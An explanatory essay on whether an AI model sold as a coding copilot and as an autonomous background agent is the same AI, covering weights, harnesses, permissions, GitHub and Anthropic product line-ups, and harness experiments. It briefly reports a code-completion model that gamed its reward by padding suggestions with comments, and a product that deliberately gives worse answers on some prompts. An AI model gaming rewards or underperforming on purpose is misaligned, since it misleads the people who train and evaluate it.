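# The same AI model deployed as a copilot and as an autonomous agent

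## One model, two kinds of product

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Software companies now sell the same model in two kinds of product. In a copilot, a person directs the work step by step and the model suggests, explains or edits. In an autonomous agent, the model pursues a stated goal through many actions without a person deciding on each one. Programming tools are the clearest example of the same model being sold both ways.

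For example, in July 2026 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, made Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 available in code editors such as Visual Studio Code, on the GitHub website and in Copilot cloud agent, a product that works in the background (GitHub, 2026). GitHub uses the brand name Copilot for all of these, but a lower-case "copilot" is a product that a person steers.

Suppose a developer has a failing test, a small program that checks whether another program does what it should. She opens the chat panel in her editor, selects Opus 5 and asks why the test fails. The model returns an explanation, perhaps with a few corrected lines of code. The project doesn't change until she adds those lines, and she reruns the test herself.

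Then she writes up the same bug as an issue, an entry in the project's list of open problems, and assigns it to Copilot with the same model selected. The cloud agent gets a temporary computing environment where it can read the code, change it and run the tests. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session lasts at most 59 minutes, and the agent works on one branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and opens one pull request (a proposed code change for review). She doesn't have to decide anything until the agent finishes and requests her review.

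The two episodes involve the same model and the same bug, but the developer's role in each is very different. Whether the copilot and the agent are two kinds of AI, or one kind under two product names, depends on where that difference comes from.

### The parts of a product

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Strictly speaking, two products run the same model when they run the same weights. The same weights can still give different answers to the same question, because products usually choose each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities computed from the weights.

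Post-training follows a model's initial training on large text collections. It teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and behave in chosen ways. Because post-training changes the model's weights, it affects every product that uses those weights.

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions, context and tools, and determines when to stop. The model itself produces only text. To edit a file or run a command, it outputs a tool call, which is structured text specifying the action, and the harness carries out that action.

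*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's family of coding products. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In the developer's case, the output might be the error message from the failing test. The cycle ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call. A simpler assistant has no such cycle. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the editor selects an assistant's context beforehand, whereas an agent can use search tools to find the relevant code itself.

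A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions run immediately, which need approval and which the harness blocks. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. Because the two are separate, an agent may have permission to run any command inside a sandbox that gives it access to very little.

### Autonomy, capability and interface

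Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It places the copilot at the lowest level, where the user is the operator.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" uses a running example in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the agent's level of autonomy changes. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent offers search queries and summaries along the way. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, and the user comments and asks for changes but may not be able to take over directly.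 The example is hypothetical, so it shows that a designer could set autonomy separately from the model and tools, but it doesn't show that real products behave this way.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy mainly as the developer's choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) differs slightly. It describes autonomy as emerging in a deployment from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design, and therefore as "not a fixed property of a model or system". If that is right, changing the model's weights can change its autonomy even if every setting stays the same.

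Capability is what the model can do, and it is separate from autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple chore. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore rates an agent's technical capability separately from the autonomy that an organisation allows it. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but does not determine it. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so a high score can be mistaken for evidence of autonomy that nobody tested.

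Usage data give some reason to think that a model's autonomy in use doesn't depend only on its capability. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest stretches of work without a stop (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that if capability alone drove it, each new model should have produced a jump. The evidence is indirect, since the user base was growing quickly at the time and duration is only a rough proxy for autonomy.

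The interface doesn't reliably show which kind of product a developer is using. Copilot also has an "agent mode", which she can select in the same chat panel she uses to ask questions. She types a goal, and the agent plans, edits files, runs the tests and repeats until they pass, while she watches and can step in. GitHub distinguishes this mode from the background agent mainly by pacing and oversight. The developer oversees agent mode continuously in the editor, while she oversees the background agent at the pull request. A prompt in a chat window can also start the background agent, so the same text box may lead to an explanation, to edits on the developer's own machine or to a job that runs elsewhere while she does something else.

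### From autocomplete to background agents

These products arrived within about four years. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021 as an autocomplete tool that suggested lines or whole functions for the developer to accept. ChatGPT added conversation in November 2022. Quispe and Xu (2026) recount in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that by mid-2023 programmers could choose from many assistants, but none could open a second file or run a test unprompted. Interactive agents reached a mass market between November 2024 and May 2025. Copilot's agent mode and the preview of Claude Code both came out in February 2025, and background agents followed the same year.

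Quispe and Xu divide this history by who executes the work. With older tools, the developer inserts and runs what the model proposes. Newer tools edit the files, run the commands, read the errors and try again, while the developer specifies the task and checks the result.

In 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT wrapped chat models in loops with access to files, which is roughly what an agent harness does. They did not work well, which suggests that software alone does not explain the later success of agents. On SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a real GitHub issue and asks for a working fix, the best model of that period resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 resolved more than 70 percent. The later figure comes from a human-validated set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.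 Robbes and colleagues attribute the rise of agents to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and to the AI laboratories' work on tool calling, both of which are changes in the model. But harnesses also improved over the same years, so the effects of the two cannot be separated from this history.

### Two forms of the claim, and a rival

The claim that only product framing separates assistive from autonomous AI can mean two things, and people who argue about it do not always say which.

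The label claim is that copilot and agent differ only in name and presentation. The configuration claim is weaker: they differ in real ways, but all of those differences are outside the weights, in the harness, the tools, the permissions and the sandbox. Someone who holds the configuration claim can agree with everything in the developer's story and still maintain that GitHub configured one unchanged model in two ways.

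The rival view is that training puts the difference into the weights. Where both products run the same weights, the difference can't come from training separate models for chat and agents. But a company can train a single model to answer when it has only a question, and to plan, act, check and sometimes stop when a harness offers it tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes some training of this kind, in which the company constructs ambiguous situations and reinforces the model's choice to pause rather than assume. The resulting habit is in the weights whichever product runs them, though most of it may never appear in a chat panel.

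### Holding one part fixed

We can separate these views by changing one part at a time. A fixed-weights comparison keeps the same model and changes the product around it. GitHub's customers can make the reverse comparison, changing the model within the same product, because GitHub lets them choose among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for many cloud agent tasks.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, provides the cleanest example of the first design. Lewis ran one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under two configurations of one harness. The control showed the model the whole conversation in time order and stopped when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. The treatment shortened older tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the model repeated a failing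 command. With a small window, the model solved 43 tasks under the control and 72 under the treatment. With a window about thirteen times larger, the gap nearly closed. The weights were identical throughout, so they cannot explain the gain. However, Lewis changed several rules at once, so we cannot tell from the result which of them mattered.

Any such comparison needs a second control, because the same agent can give different results when run twice. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13 percent. A difference between products therefore counts only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of one product. Such differences are hard to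 detect in small samples. With 45 tasks, the design would detect a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) varies both the model and the harness, testing three models with each of three harnesses on 642 tasks. It attributes 32 percent of the variance in success to the task, 2.7 percent to the model and 0.3 percent to the harness. The last figure does not support the label claim, because all three harnesses were agent harnesses, which let the model act on the code. Switching between them is a much smaller change than switching from a chat panel that cannot run a test to an agent that can.

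With these controls in place, it is possible to say what each view predicts. Write y(w, p) for some outcome when weights w run in product p: bugs fixed, files changed, or decisions that a person had to make. The gap between the products for a given model is then

G(w) = y(w, agent) − y(w, copilot).

If the label claim is true, G(w) is no larger than the variation between reruns, whichever outcome one picks. A single large, repeatable gap would refute it. The opening case already looks like one if the outcome is the number of steps the developer carried out herself. She can turn the chat answer into the same fix by pasting and testing, so a fair comparison has to count her work along with the finished code.

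Under the configuration claim, the gap between the two products can be large, but it must come from the settings. If the claim is right, the same harness, tools and permissions should produce a similar gap for any competent model. It would count against the claim if the gap, G(w), depended heavily on how a company trained w. A stronger model that does better in both products is no evidence either way, because the gap may stay the same. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned by developers on recorded runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. Some of a harness's apparent quality may therefore come from how well it fits the model's weights.

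The rival view would be weakened if a model without training for agent work performed as well in an agent harness as a model with it. The 2023 loops suggest that such models perform worse, but those models were also weaker in general. Comparing the two products with the same weights cannot settle the question alone, because it shows that the product brought out a behaviour but not whether training put it there. The decisive test would run two versions of one model, identical except for post-training on agent tasks, in both products.

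## Which coding products run on the same model

A comparison of real copilots and autonomous agents can hold the model's weights fixed only if a vendor sells the same model in both. GitHub is the easiest vendor to check because its customers choose the model themselves and it announces where each new model is available.

In September 2026, GitHub added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Customers on most paid plans can select it in Visual Studio Code and other editors, on github.com, in Copilot CLI (a version that runs in a terminal, where the user types commands) and in the background agent. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, which GitHub added in July (GitHub, 2026), are available in the same places. GitHub recommends one of them, Terra, for "everyday interactive and agentic coding". It promotes Astra mainly for long autonomous tasks, but customers can also select Astra in GitHub's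 phone app and ask it a question.

This overlap is recent. At first, GitHub ran every background task on a single default model. In December 2025 it let individual subscribers choose. GitHub's *Model picker for Copilot coding agent for Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers* lists the options as Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Auto, which leaves the choice to GitHub. The company has since renamed Copilot coding agent to Copilot cloud agent, though its Astra announcement still uses the old name.

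Inside the editor, the copilot and the agent run on nearly all the same models. Copilot Chat has an ask mode for questions, an edit mode for changes to files and the agent mode described earlier. GitHub's June 2026 table of supported models lists GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 for all three modes. A developer could therefore put a question to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI specialised for programming, and then give the same model a goal to pursue in agent mode.

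The background agent's list was shorter. In June GitHub listed two OpenAI models for it (GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 mini), three Claude models and two Google Gemini models. The list omitted GPT-5.3-Codex, the full GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, although GitHub (2026) had announced in April that customers could select GPT-5.5 in the cloud agent. The documentation may have been out of date. Because it doesn't always match GitHub's announcements, a developer who wants to compare the two products has to check the model picker in each one.

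### The other vendors

OpenAI used to offer separate Codex models for programming. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, in Codex and in its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. GPT-5.4 took over the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and there has been no separate Codex model since, according to an OpenAI manager cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 is called GPT-5.4 Thinking. ChatGPT also has a line of Instant models, which OpenAI expects to develop at a different speed, so someone who uses ChatGPT with an Instant model and Codex with GPT-5.4 is using two different models.

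Anthropic sells a chat app, an agent for office work called Cowork, and Claude Code. TechSpot reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 through its API, cloud platforms and the Claude desktop app, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer version. Such a release gives chat users and developers who build agents access to the same model, but it doesn't show that the three products have the same default model.

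GitHub also hosts Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agents, and in April it let customers choose the model for both on its website (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models for Anthropic's agent, and the cloud agent's June list also included it. Customers could therefore run a model with the same name in both GitHub's and Anthropic's agent harnesses, which helps to separate the effects of the harness from those of the weights.

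The code editor Cursor also has a cloud agent. In *Xhigh reasoning unavailable*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, users discuss running GPT-5.5 both from the desktop editor and in the cloud.

The table lists models that vendors or reporters have documented for each product. The entries date from different months, so a product may now offer models that aren't in its row.

| Product | Kind of use | Documented models | Source |
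|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot on github.com and in editors | Copilot, with agent mode in editors | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GitHub; GitHub |
| Copilot cloud agent | Background agent | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GitHub; GitHub |
| ChatGPT | Chat assistant | GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | OpenAI |
| Codex | Coding agent | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | OpenAI |
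| OpenAI's Codex agent on GitHub | Coding agent | GPT-5.4 and its smaller nano version; the Codex versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 | GitHub |
| Anthropic's Claude agent on GitHub | Coding agent | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | GitHub |
| Claude desktop app | Chat and longer tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | TechSpot |
| Cursor, desktop editor | Interactive coding | GPT-5.5 | *Xhigh reasoning unavailable* |
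| Cursor, cloud agent | Background agent | GPT-5.5 | *Xhigh reasoning unavailable* |

### Autocomplete is an exception

Autocomplete, the oldest copilot product, is an exception because its inline suggestions come from a different model. According to GitHub's chat instructions, changing the model in Copilot Chat doesn't affect these suggestions. They have their own model setting, though GitHub warns that the picker may contain only one model.

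GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains why the company trains a custom model for code completion. The model receives the code before and after the cursor and has to produce text that joins the two, a task called fill-in-the-middle. General chat models write good code from a description but do this badly. They insert text at the wrong position, repeat code before the cursor or overwrite code after it.

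GitHub first trained its model further on code from nearly 10 million software repositories, then fine-tuned it on examples of filling gaps in code, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. An early version learned to collect reward by padding its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. The company reports that developers accept the finished model's suggestions 12 percent more often than before and keep 20 percent more of the suggested text, and that suggestions arrive with 35 percent less delay. Delay matters because a suggestion is useless once the developer has typed the line herself.

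GitHub calls completion the most widely used Copilot feature. Both the label claim and the configuration claim are false for completion, because it runs different weights from the cloud agent, and GitHub and the model makers trained the two sets of weights for different jobs. The description of Copilot and its cloud agent as "the same AI" can apply only to Copilot's chat panel.

Some models are also specialised for agents, such as OpenAI's earlier Codex models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was among the first three models that customers could choose for GitHub's background agent. But the June table shows that GitHub also offered Codex models for plain questions, so a vendor can specialise a model for agents and still sell it as a copilot.

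### Automatic selection

Many developers never choose a model. If they leave the model picker on Auto, GitHub chooses for them, and paying customers get a 10 percent discount on model costs. GitHub also uses Auto when a customer starts a cloud agent task somewhere that has no model picker.

Auto can choose different models in different products. GitHub (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as examples of its choices in Copilot CLI in April. For chat on the web, GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) gives nearly the same examples, but with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The choice also depends on the request. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026), Auto estimates, among other things, how hard a bug is to diagnose and how much the task depends on coordinating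 tools. A quick question and a long agent task are therefore likely to go to different models, even within one product.

This is a problem for anyone who compares the products using data from ordinary customers. Suppose Auto sends agent tasks to a model with weights wₐ and chat questions to a cheaper one with weights w꜀. In the notation introduced earlier, the difference an observer sees is

y(wₐ, agent) − y(w꜀, copilot) = G(w꜀) + [y(wₐ, agent) − y(w꜀, agent)].

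The first term on the right is the gap between the products when both use the same model, which is the gap that the argument about framing concerns. The term in brackets is the effect of using a better model in the agent. An observer who doesn't know which model handled each request can't separate the two effects, and will probably give the agent product too much credit. The tasks also differ, which further complicates the comparison.

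Users can avoid this by selecting the same model in both products. GitHub also shows which model it used when the user hovers over a chat response, and at the end of a cloud agent response. But in March 2026 GitHub removed Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 from the models that students could select manually (Roboin Blog, 2026). Companies can also restrict which models their employees use. Administrators had to enable Opus 5 before anyone could use it, whereas GitHub enables Astra by default unless an administrator has turned off Astra or the default setting.

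### Same name, different settings

Even when a developer selects the same model in both products, the products can run it with different settings. One of the most important is reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model generates while working through a problem before it answers. More effort can improve answers to hard problems, but it costs more.

GitHub made this setting available in Visual Studio Code, Copilot CLI and the Copilot app in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and in the cloud agent two months later (GitHub, *Customize the reasoning level for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Between those dates, developers could raise a model's reasoning effort in their editor but not when the cloud agent used the same model. If the agent had done worse on a hard bug that summer, the missing setting might have been the cause, rather than anything about autonomous work.

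Cursor's web menu for starting cloud agents similarly lacked the highest effort level for GPT-5.5. A support reply in a forum thread said that users could start the agent at that level from the desktop editor and the setting would carry over. The reply added that Cursor might not have intended this and that the behaviour could change. Two cloud runs of the same model could therefore use different effort levels depending on where the user started them.

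Context length can also differ between products. In Codex, GPT-5.4 had a standard context window of 272,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), with experimental support for a million. In ChatGPT, OpenAI kept the window the same size as the previous model's. Lewis's experiment showed that window size can determine whether a harness helps, so this difference could matter on a large project. But a model may not make full use of a very long window. On Graphwalks, a test in which a model traces connections through a network described in a long text, GPT-5.4 scored 93 percent on one task with inputs up to 128,000 tokens and 21 percent on the same task with inputs between 256,000 and a million.

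Two products may also run different weights under the same model name. A snapshot is a model's weights as of a particular date. GitHub's pickers show names such as "Claude Opus 4.7" without a date, so if a vendor updated the snapshot in one product before another, the user would see the same name in both.

Differences in effort and context length are compatible with the configuration claim because these settings don't change the model's weights. A difference in snapshots would contradict the claim, because the products would no longer be running the same model.

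### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). They differ in their safeguards, which Anthropic applies while the model is running, as a layer separate from the weights, according to Nachez in *Same model, different safeguards*.

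Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check for risky requests. When they flag certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), the request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose a programmer asks Fable to tidy up a function, then asks for code that exploits a security flaw. The newer model answers the first request, but Opus may answer the second. An approved Mythos user can get both answers from the newer model. The two products therefore run identical weights for the first request but may run different ones for the second.

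Fable also gives deliberately worse answers to prompts about building the most advanced AI systems, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. This difference would be harder for a user to notice, and a researcher who tested Fable on such prompts would underestimate what its weights can do.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version in September. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing the pair as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Mythos 5.1 remains restricted to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The safeguards can also change while the name stays the same. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards after its release to block fewer harmless requests, so an earlier test of Fable 5 might give a different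 result if repeated.

Fable and Mythos show that a vendor can make the same model behave very differently without retraining it. This makes the configuration claim more plausible for copilots and agents. But Fable and Mythos are not a copilot and an agent, so the example doesn't show that the claim is true of those products or settle whether the distinction between them is only framing.

The same safeguards can also affect a copilot and an agent differently. Opus 5 in Copilot may refuse some security-related requests, and GitHub advises users to rephrase a blocked request or select another model. A developer using the chat panel can do that within seconds. If a request is blocked during a background task, she isn't there to rephrase it and may not find out until she looks at the result.

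### What outsiders can check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep these models' weights on servers that customers can't inspect. When GitHub's picker shows Opus 5 in both chat and the cloud agent, the evidence that both use the same weights is GitHub's label and Anthropic's assurance. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since maintaining a secret second model would be expensive and OpenAI's recent change went in the opposite direction. But the label isn't meant as a guarantee for researchers, and it doesn't record the snapshot or every filter applied to prompts and answers. GitHub runs its own content filters on both, so Opus 5 in Copilot may not respond exactly as it does in Anthropic's products.

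An outsider could test whether both products run on the same model by sending them the same prompt many times and comparing the answers. If the answers differed, the cause could be the harness rather than the weights. Similar answers would be only weak evidence that the weights are the same, since a small change in them might affect only prompts that nobody tried.

Researchers can remove most of the hidden settings by using the API, where they can request a model by name, fix the effort level and build both a chat harness and an agent harness around it. However, this tests their own harnesses, not the ones that GitHub or OpenAI sells. With an open model, such as the Qwen model in Lewis's experiment, they can also confirm that both configurations load the same file. For the commercial products, they can record the model's name, the effort level, the context length and the date of each run,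 but they have to take the vendor's word that the weights are identical.

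## How the surrounding software turns answers into actions

The model can only propose a code change, whether it runs in a chat panel or a background agent. A person or the harness has to make the change and run the test, so much of the difference between the products depends on what the harness does with the model's reply.

### The agent loop

Programmers call the cycle described earlier for Codex the agent loop. With permission checks and limits on time and length added, it looks roughly like this:

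```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task

while time and tokens remain:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    if the permission mode allows the call:
        result = run(tool call)
    else:
        result = "call refused"
    context = context + reply + result
    if context is almost full:
        context = instructions + tool descriptions + task + summary of the work so far
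```

The first line assembles everything the model will receive. The instructions come from both the vendor and the project. Thoughtworks' *What is an AI agent harness?* gives examples of project instructions, including coding standards, the test command and the parts of the code that need special care. The tool descriptions list the actions the model can request, which in Copilot's agent mode include `read_file`, `edit_file` and `run_in_terminal`. The task is what the developer typed or the text of the issue she assigned.

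The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole record again each time. A tool call has a fixed format that includes the tool's name and details such as the command to run. The harness can't run a call in the wrong format, so even this simple loop depends on an ability in the model's weights. Robbes and colleagues therefore count reliable structured output among the abilities a model needs for agent work.

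In most runs, the loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, so the model determines when the work is finished. The harness can also stop the loop earlier, for example when a run reaches GitHub's 59-minute limit. Some harnesses require a person's approval before they run a sensitive call.

If the list of tools is empty, the model has nothing to call, so the loop ends after one reply, which is a chat answer. With tools for searching, editing and running commands, the same few lines of code become an agent. This fits the configuration claim. However, the code doesn't show whether a given model will use the tools well. The projects of 2023 also put chat models in loops, with poor results.

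### One failing test in four products

Suppose an online shop takes 10 percent off orders of $20 or more. A test checks that a $20 order costs $18, and it fails because the program charges $20. The mistake is in `discounts.py`, which applies the discount only to orders above $20.

The developer doesn't know that `invoices.py` contains a copy of the rule with the same mistake. A second test checks that the invoice matches the price charged. It passes because both figures are wrong in the same way, but it will fail as soon as someone corrects only `discounts.py`.

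She could fix this with any of four products. We assume that one model serves all four, although GitHub uses a separate model for code suggestions.

With code suggestions, she finds the faulty comparison herself, deletes it and starts to retype the line. The model suggests the rest, and she accepts it. She runs all the tests, sees the invoice test fail, searches for the second copy of the rule and fixes it the same way.

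In a chat panel without tools, a developer asks why the first test fails and includes the code. The model explains that the comparison leaves out orders of exactly $20 and gives her a corrected line. She pastes it in, runs the tests and reports the new error. The model may guess that another file repeats the rule, but it can't open the project's files to check.

With an interactive agent, the developer types "make the discount test pass" and watches. The model's first reply is a tool call to run the test. Its next two calls search for the discount rule and edit `discounts.py`. The fourth runs all the tests, and the invoice test fails. The model then makes calls to read `invoices.py`, edit it and run the tests again. The tests pass, and the model's eighth reply is a short report with no tool call.

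With a background agent, she assigns the issue and does something else. The model can give the same eight replies while the agent works in a temporary computing environment, and she then receives a pull request that changes both files.

The counts in the last two rows are illustrative. Real runs vary widely, even for the same bug.

| | Code suggestion | Chat answer | Interactive agent | Background agent |
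|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the file | Developer | Developer | Model, with search tools | Model, with search tools |
| Edits the file | Developer, accepting the model's text | Developer, pasting the model's text | Harness, at the model's request | Harness, at the model's request |
| Runs the test | Developer | Developer | Harness, at the model's request | Harness, at the model's request |
| Reads the error | Developer | Developer, who passes it to the model | Model, while the developer watches | Model |
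| Decides that the work is done | Developer | Developer | Model stops; developer checks at once | Model stops; developer checks the pull request |
| Replies from the model (illustrative) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Tool calls run by the harness (illustrative) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Moving from the chat panel to the interactive agent shifts most of the work from the developer to the software. Moving from the interactive agent to the background agent can leave the loop unchanged, but the developer supervises it less closely. She can interrupt the interactive agent after its first edit, but she may not see the background agent's first edit until it has made its last. People who define an agent by who executes the work will therefore group the interactive agent with the background agent, while those who define it by supervision may group the interactive agent with chat. This probably explains some disagreements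 about whether copilots and agents really differ.

### What lets an agent work for longer

Eight replies may take only a few minutes. Longer unattended jobs depend on several other parts of the harness.

File search lets the agent find context that nobody selected for it. Searching takes time, and GitHub advises developers to link an issue to the files it concerns so that the agent has less to explore. Command execution lets the agent check its work, usually by running the project's tests. GitHub warns that its agents rely on those tests, and it lists code without tests among the jobs that don't yet suit the background agent. Without the invoice test, either agent in the example could have stopped after correcting one file, and the shop would have sent out wrong invoices.

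The context window limits how long a loop can run. Suppose the starting prompt has c tokens, each step adds a tokens, and the window holds W tokens. After n steps the prompt contains c + na tokens, so the window is full after

n = (W − c)/a

steps. Take GPT-5.4's standard window in Codex, 272,000 tokens, with illustrative values of 20,000 for the starting prompt and 3,000 for each step. The window fills after 84 steps. Because the harness resends the whole record each time, the model processes far more text than the window holds:

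nc + an(n − 1)/2 ≈ 12.1 million tokens

over those 84 calls, about 45 times the size of the window. Vendors reduce the cost with prompt caching, which stores the processed form of text that the model has already received, so that the next call can reuse it.

Context compaction makes room when the window is nearly full. The harness replaces the earlier steps with a summary, often written by the model. If the summary takes 10,000 tokens, the agent in this example has room for about 80 more steps before the window fills again. The harness can repeat this many times, but each summary may leave out something important. For example, it might record that the agent corrected `discounts.py` but omit that the agent had already tried and rejected another fix, so the agent may try that fix again.

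Subagents also save space in the main agent's context. A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own context, that does a limited job for the main agent. It might read forty files and return one paragraph, so only that paragraph is added to the main agent's context. Claude Code can start subagents to search a project or plan the next steps.

Triggers determine when a run begins. When a developer assigns an issue, she chooses to start that job. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes newer triggers that don't need such a choice. Agents can run on a schedule or respond to events on GitHub, and they can open issues and post comments. A command in Copilot CLI also schedules recurring prompts. Someone sets up the schedule once, but after that nobody decides on each run. In principle, an issue opened by one agent could start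 another agent.

Unattended jobs also have to recover from interruptions. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform where companies build and run agents, can detect an interruption and restart the work with its original input. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio*, warns that a restarted agent may repeat completed steps, such as sending a report again. A developer pasting in fixes from a chat panel would notice if she had already applied one, but an unattended system needs a record of what it has finished.

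These features have spread along with the use of agents. According to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*, GitHub reported that more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. The figure covers agents in general, so it doesn't show how many worked unattended.

### One harness in many products

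Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub now use the same harness in many of their products. In June, GitHub (2026) summarised its approach as "One runtime, many surfaces." Customers could also build their own tools with the software that runs agents in GitHub's Copilot app, and GitHub said that the same capabilities worked in the terminal and in the cloud.

In October, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending this harness across its Copilot products, and renamed it from the GitHub Copilot harness to the Microsoft Copilot harness. Nopanen reports that GitHub's engineers built it and that it already runs Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, Copilot in Visual Studio Code and Copilot Studio, which companies use to make their own agents. *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service* (Hollan, 2026) announced that Microsoft had also opened it to outside developers in Foundry.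 According to *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry* (Collier, 2026), agents there can use it to read and write files, search the web, run commands in a sandbox and start subagents.

On the same day, GitHub (2026) released a way for developers to start cloud sessions in one Copilot product and follow them in another. This makes it even harder for them to tell from the interface what kind of product they are using.

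If two products share both the weights and the harness software, they can differ only in how the vendor or the user sets up the tools, the permissions, the trigger and the place where the work runs. That is close to what the configuration claim describes. But these announcements don't establish that an ordinary chat answer passes through the same loop as a background job.

Microsoft's plans for its office products also complicate the label claim. The new Copilot app offers Chat for quick questions and Cowork for work that users delegate from start to finish. According to IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), users will soon be able to state what they need without choosing a mode, and Copilot will send the request to Chat, Cowork or Code, its tool for building small applications. Users would then no longer pick a label, but some requests would still get an immediate answer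 while others started long unattended jobs, so the difference can't consist only of labels.

### Changing the harness while the model stays the same

How much a harness matters depends on which two harnesses one compares. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found little difference between good harnesses.

METR normally tests models in two general-purpose harnesses. In the simpler one, ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. Before every action in Triframe, one subagent gives advice, several others propose actions and another group rates the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate instructions, and their makers have optimised them for their own models, so one might expect them to do better.

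METR (2026) compared models' time horizons in different harnesses, running Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

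METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair. It looked for technical faults in runs where the vendors' harnesses did badly, and it rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. However, METR's adaptations of the commercial harnesses were still rough, and it used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI specialised for programming. METR doubts that the specialised model would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller improvement could still be substantial. The result is best read as a failure to find a large advantage from these harnesses for these two models, which newer ones have since replaced.

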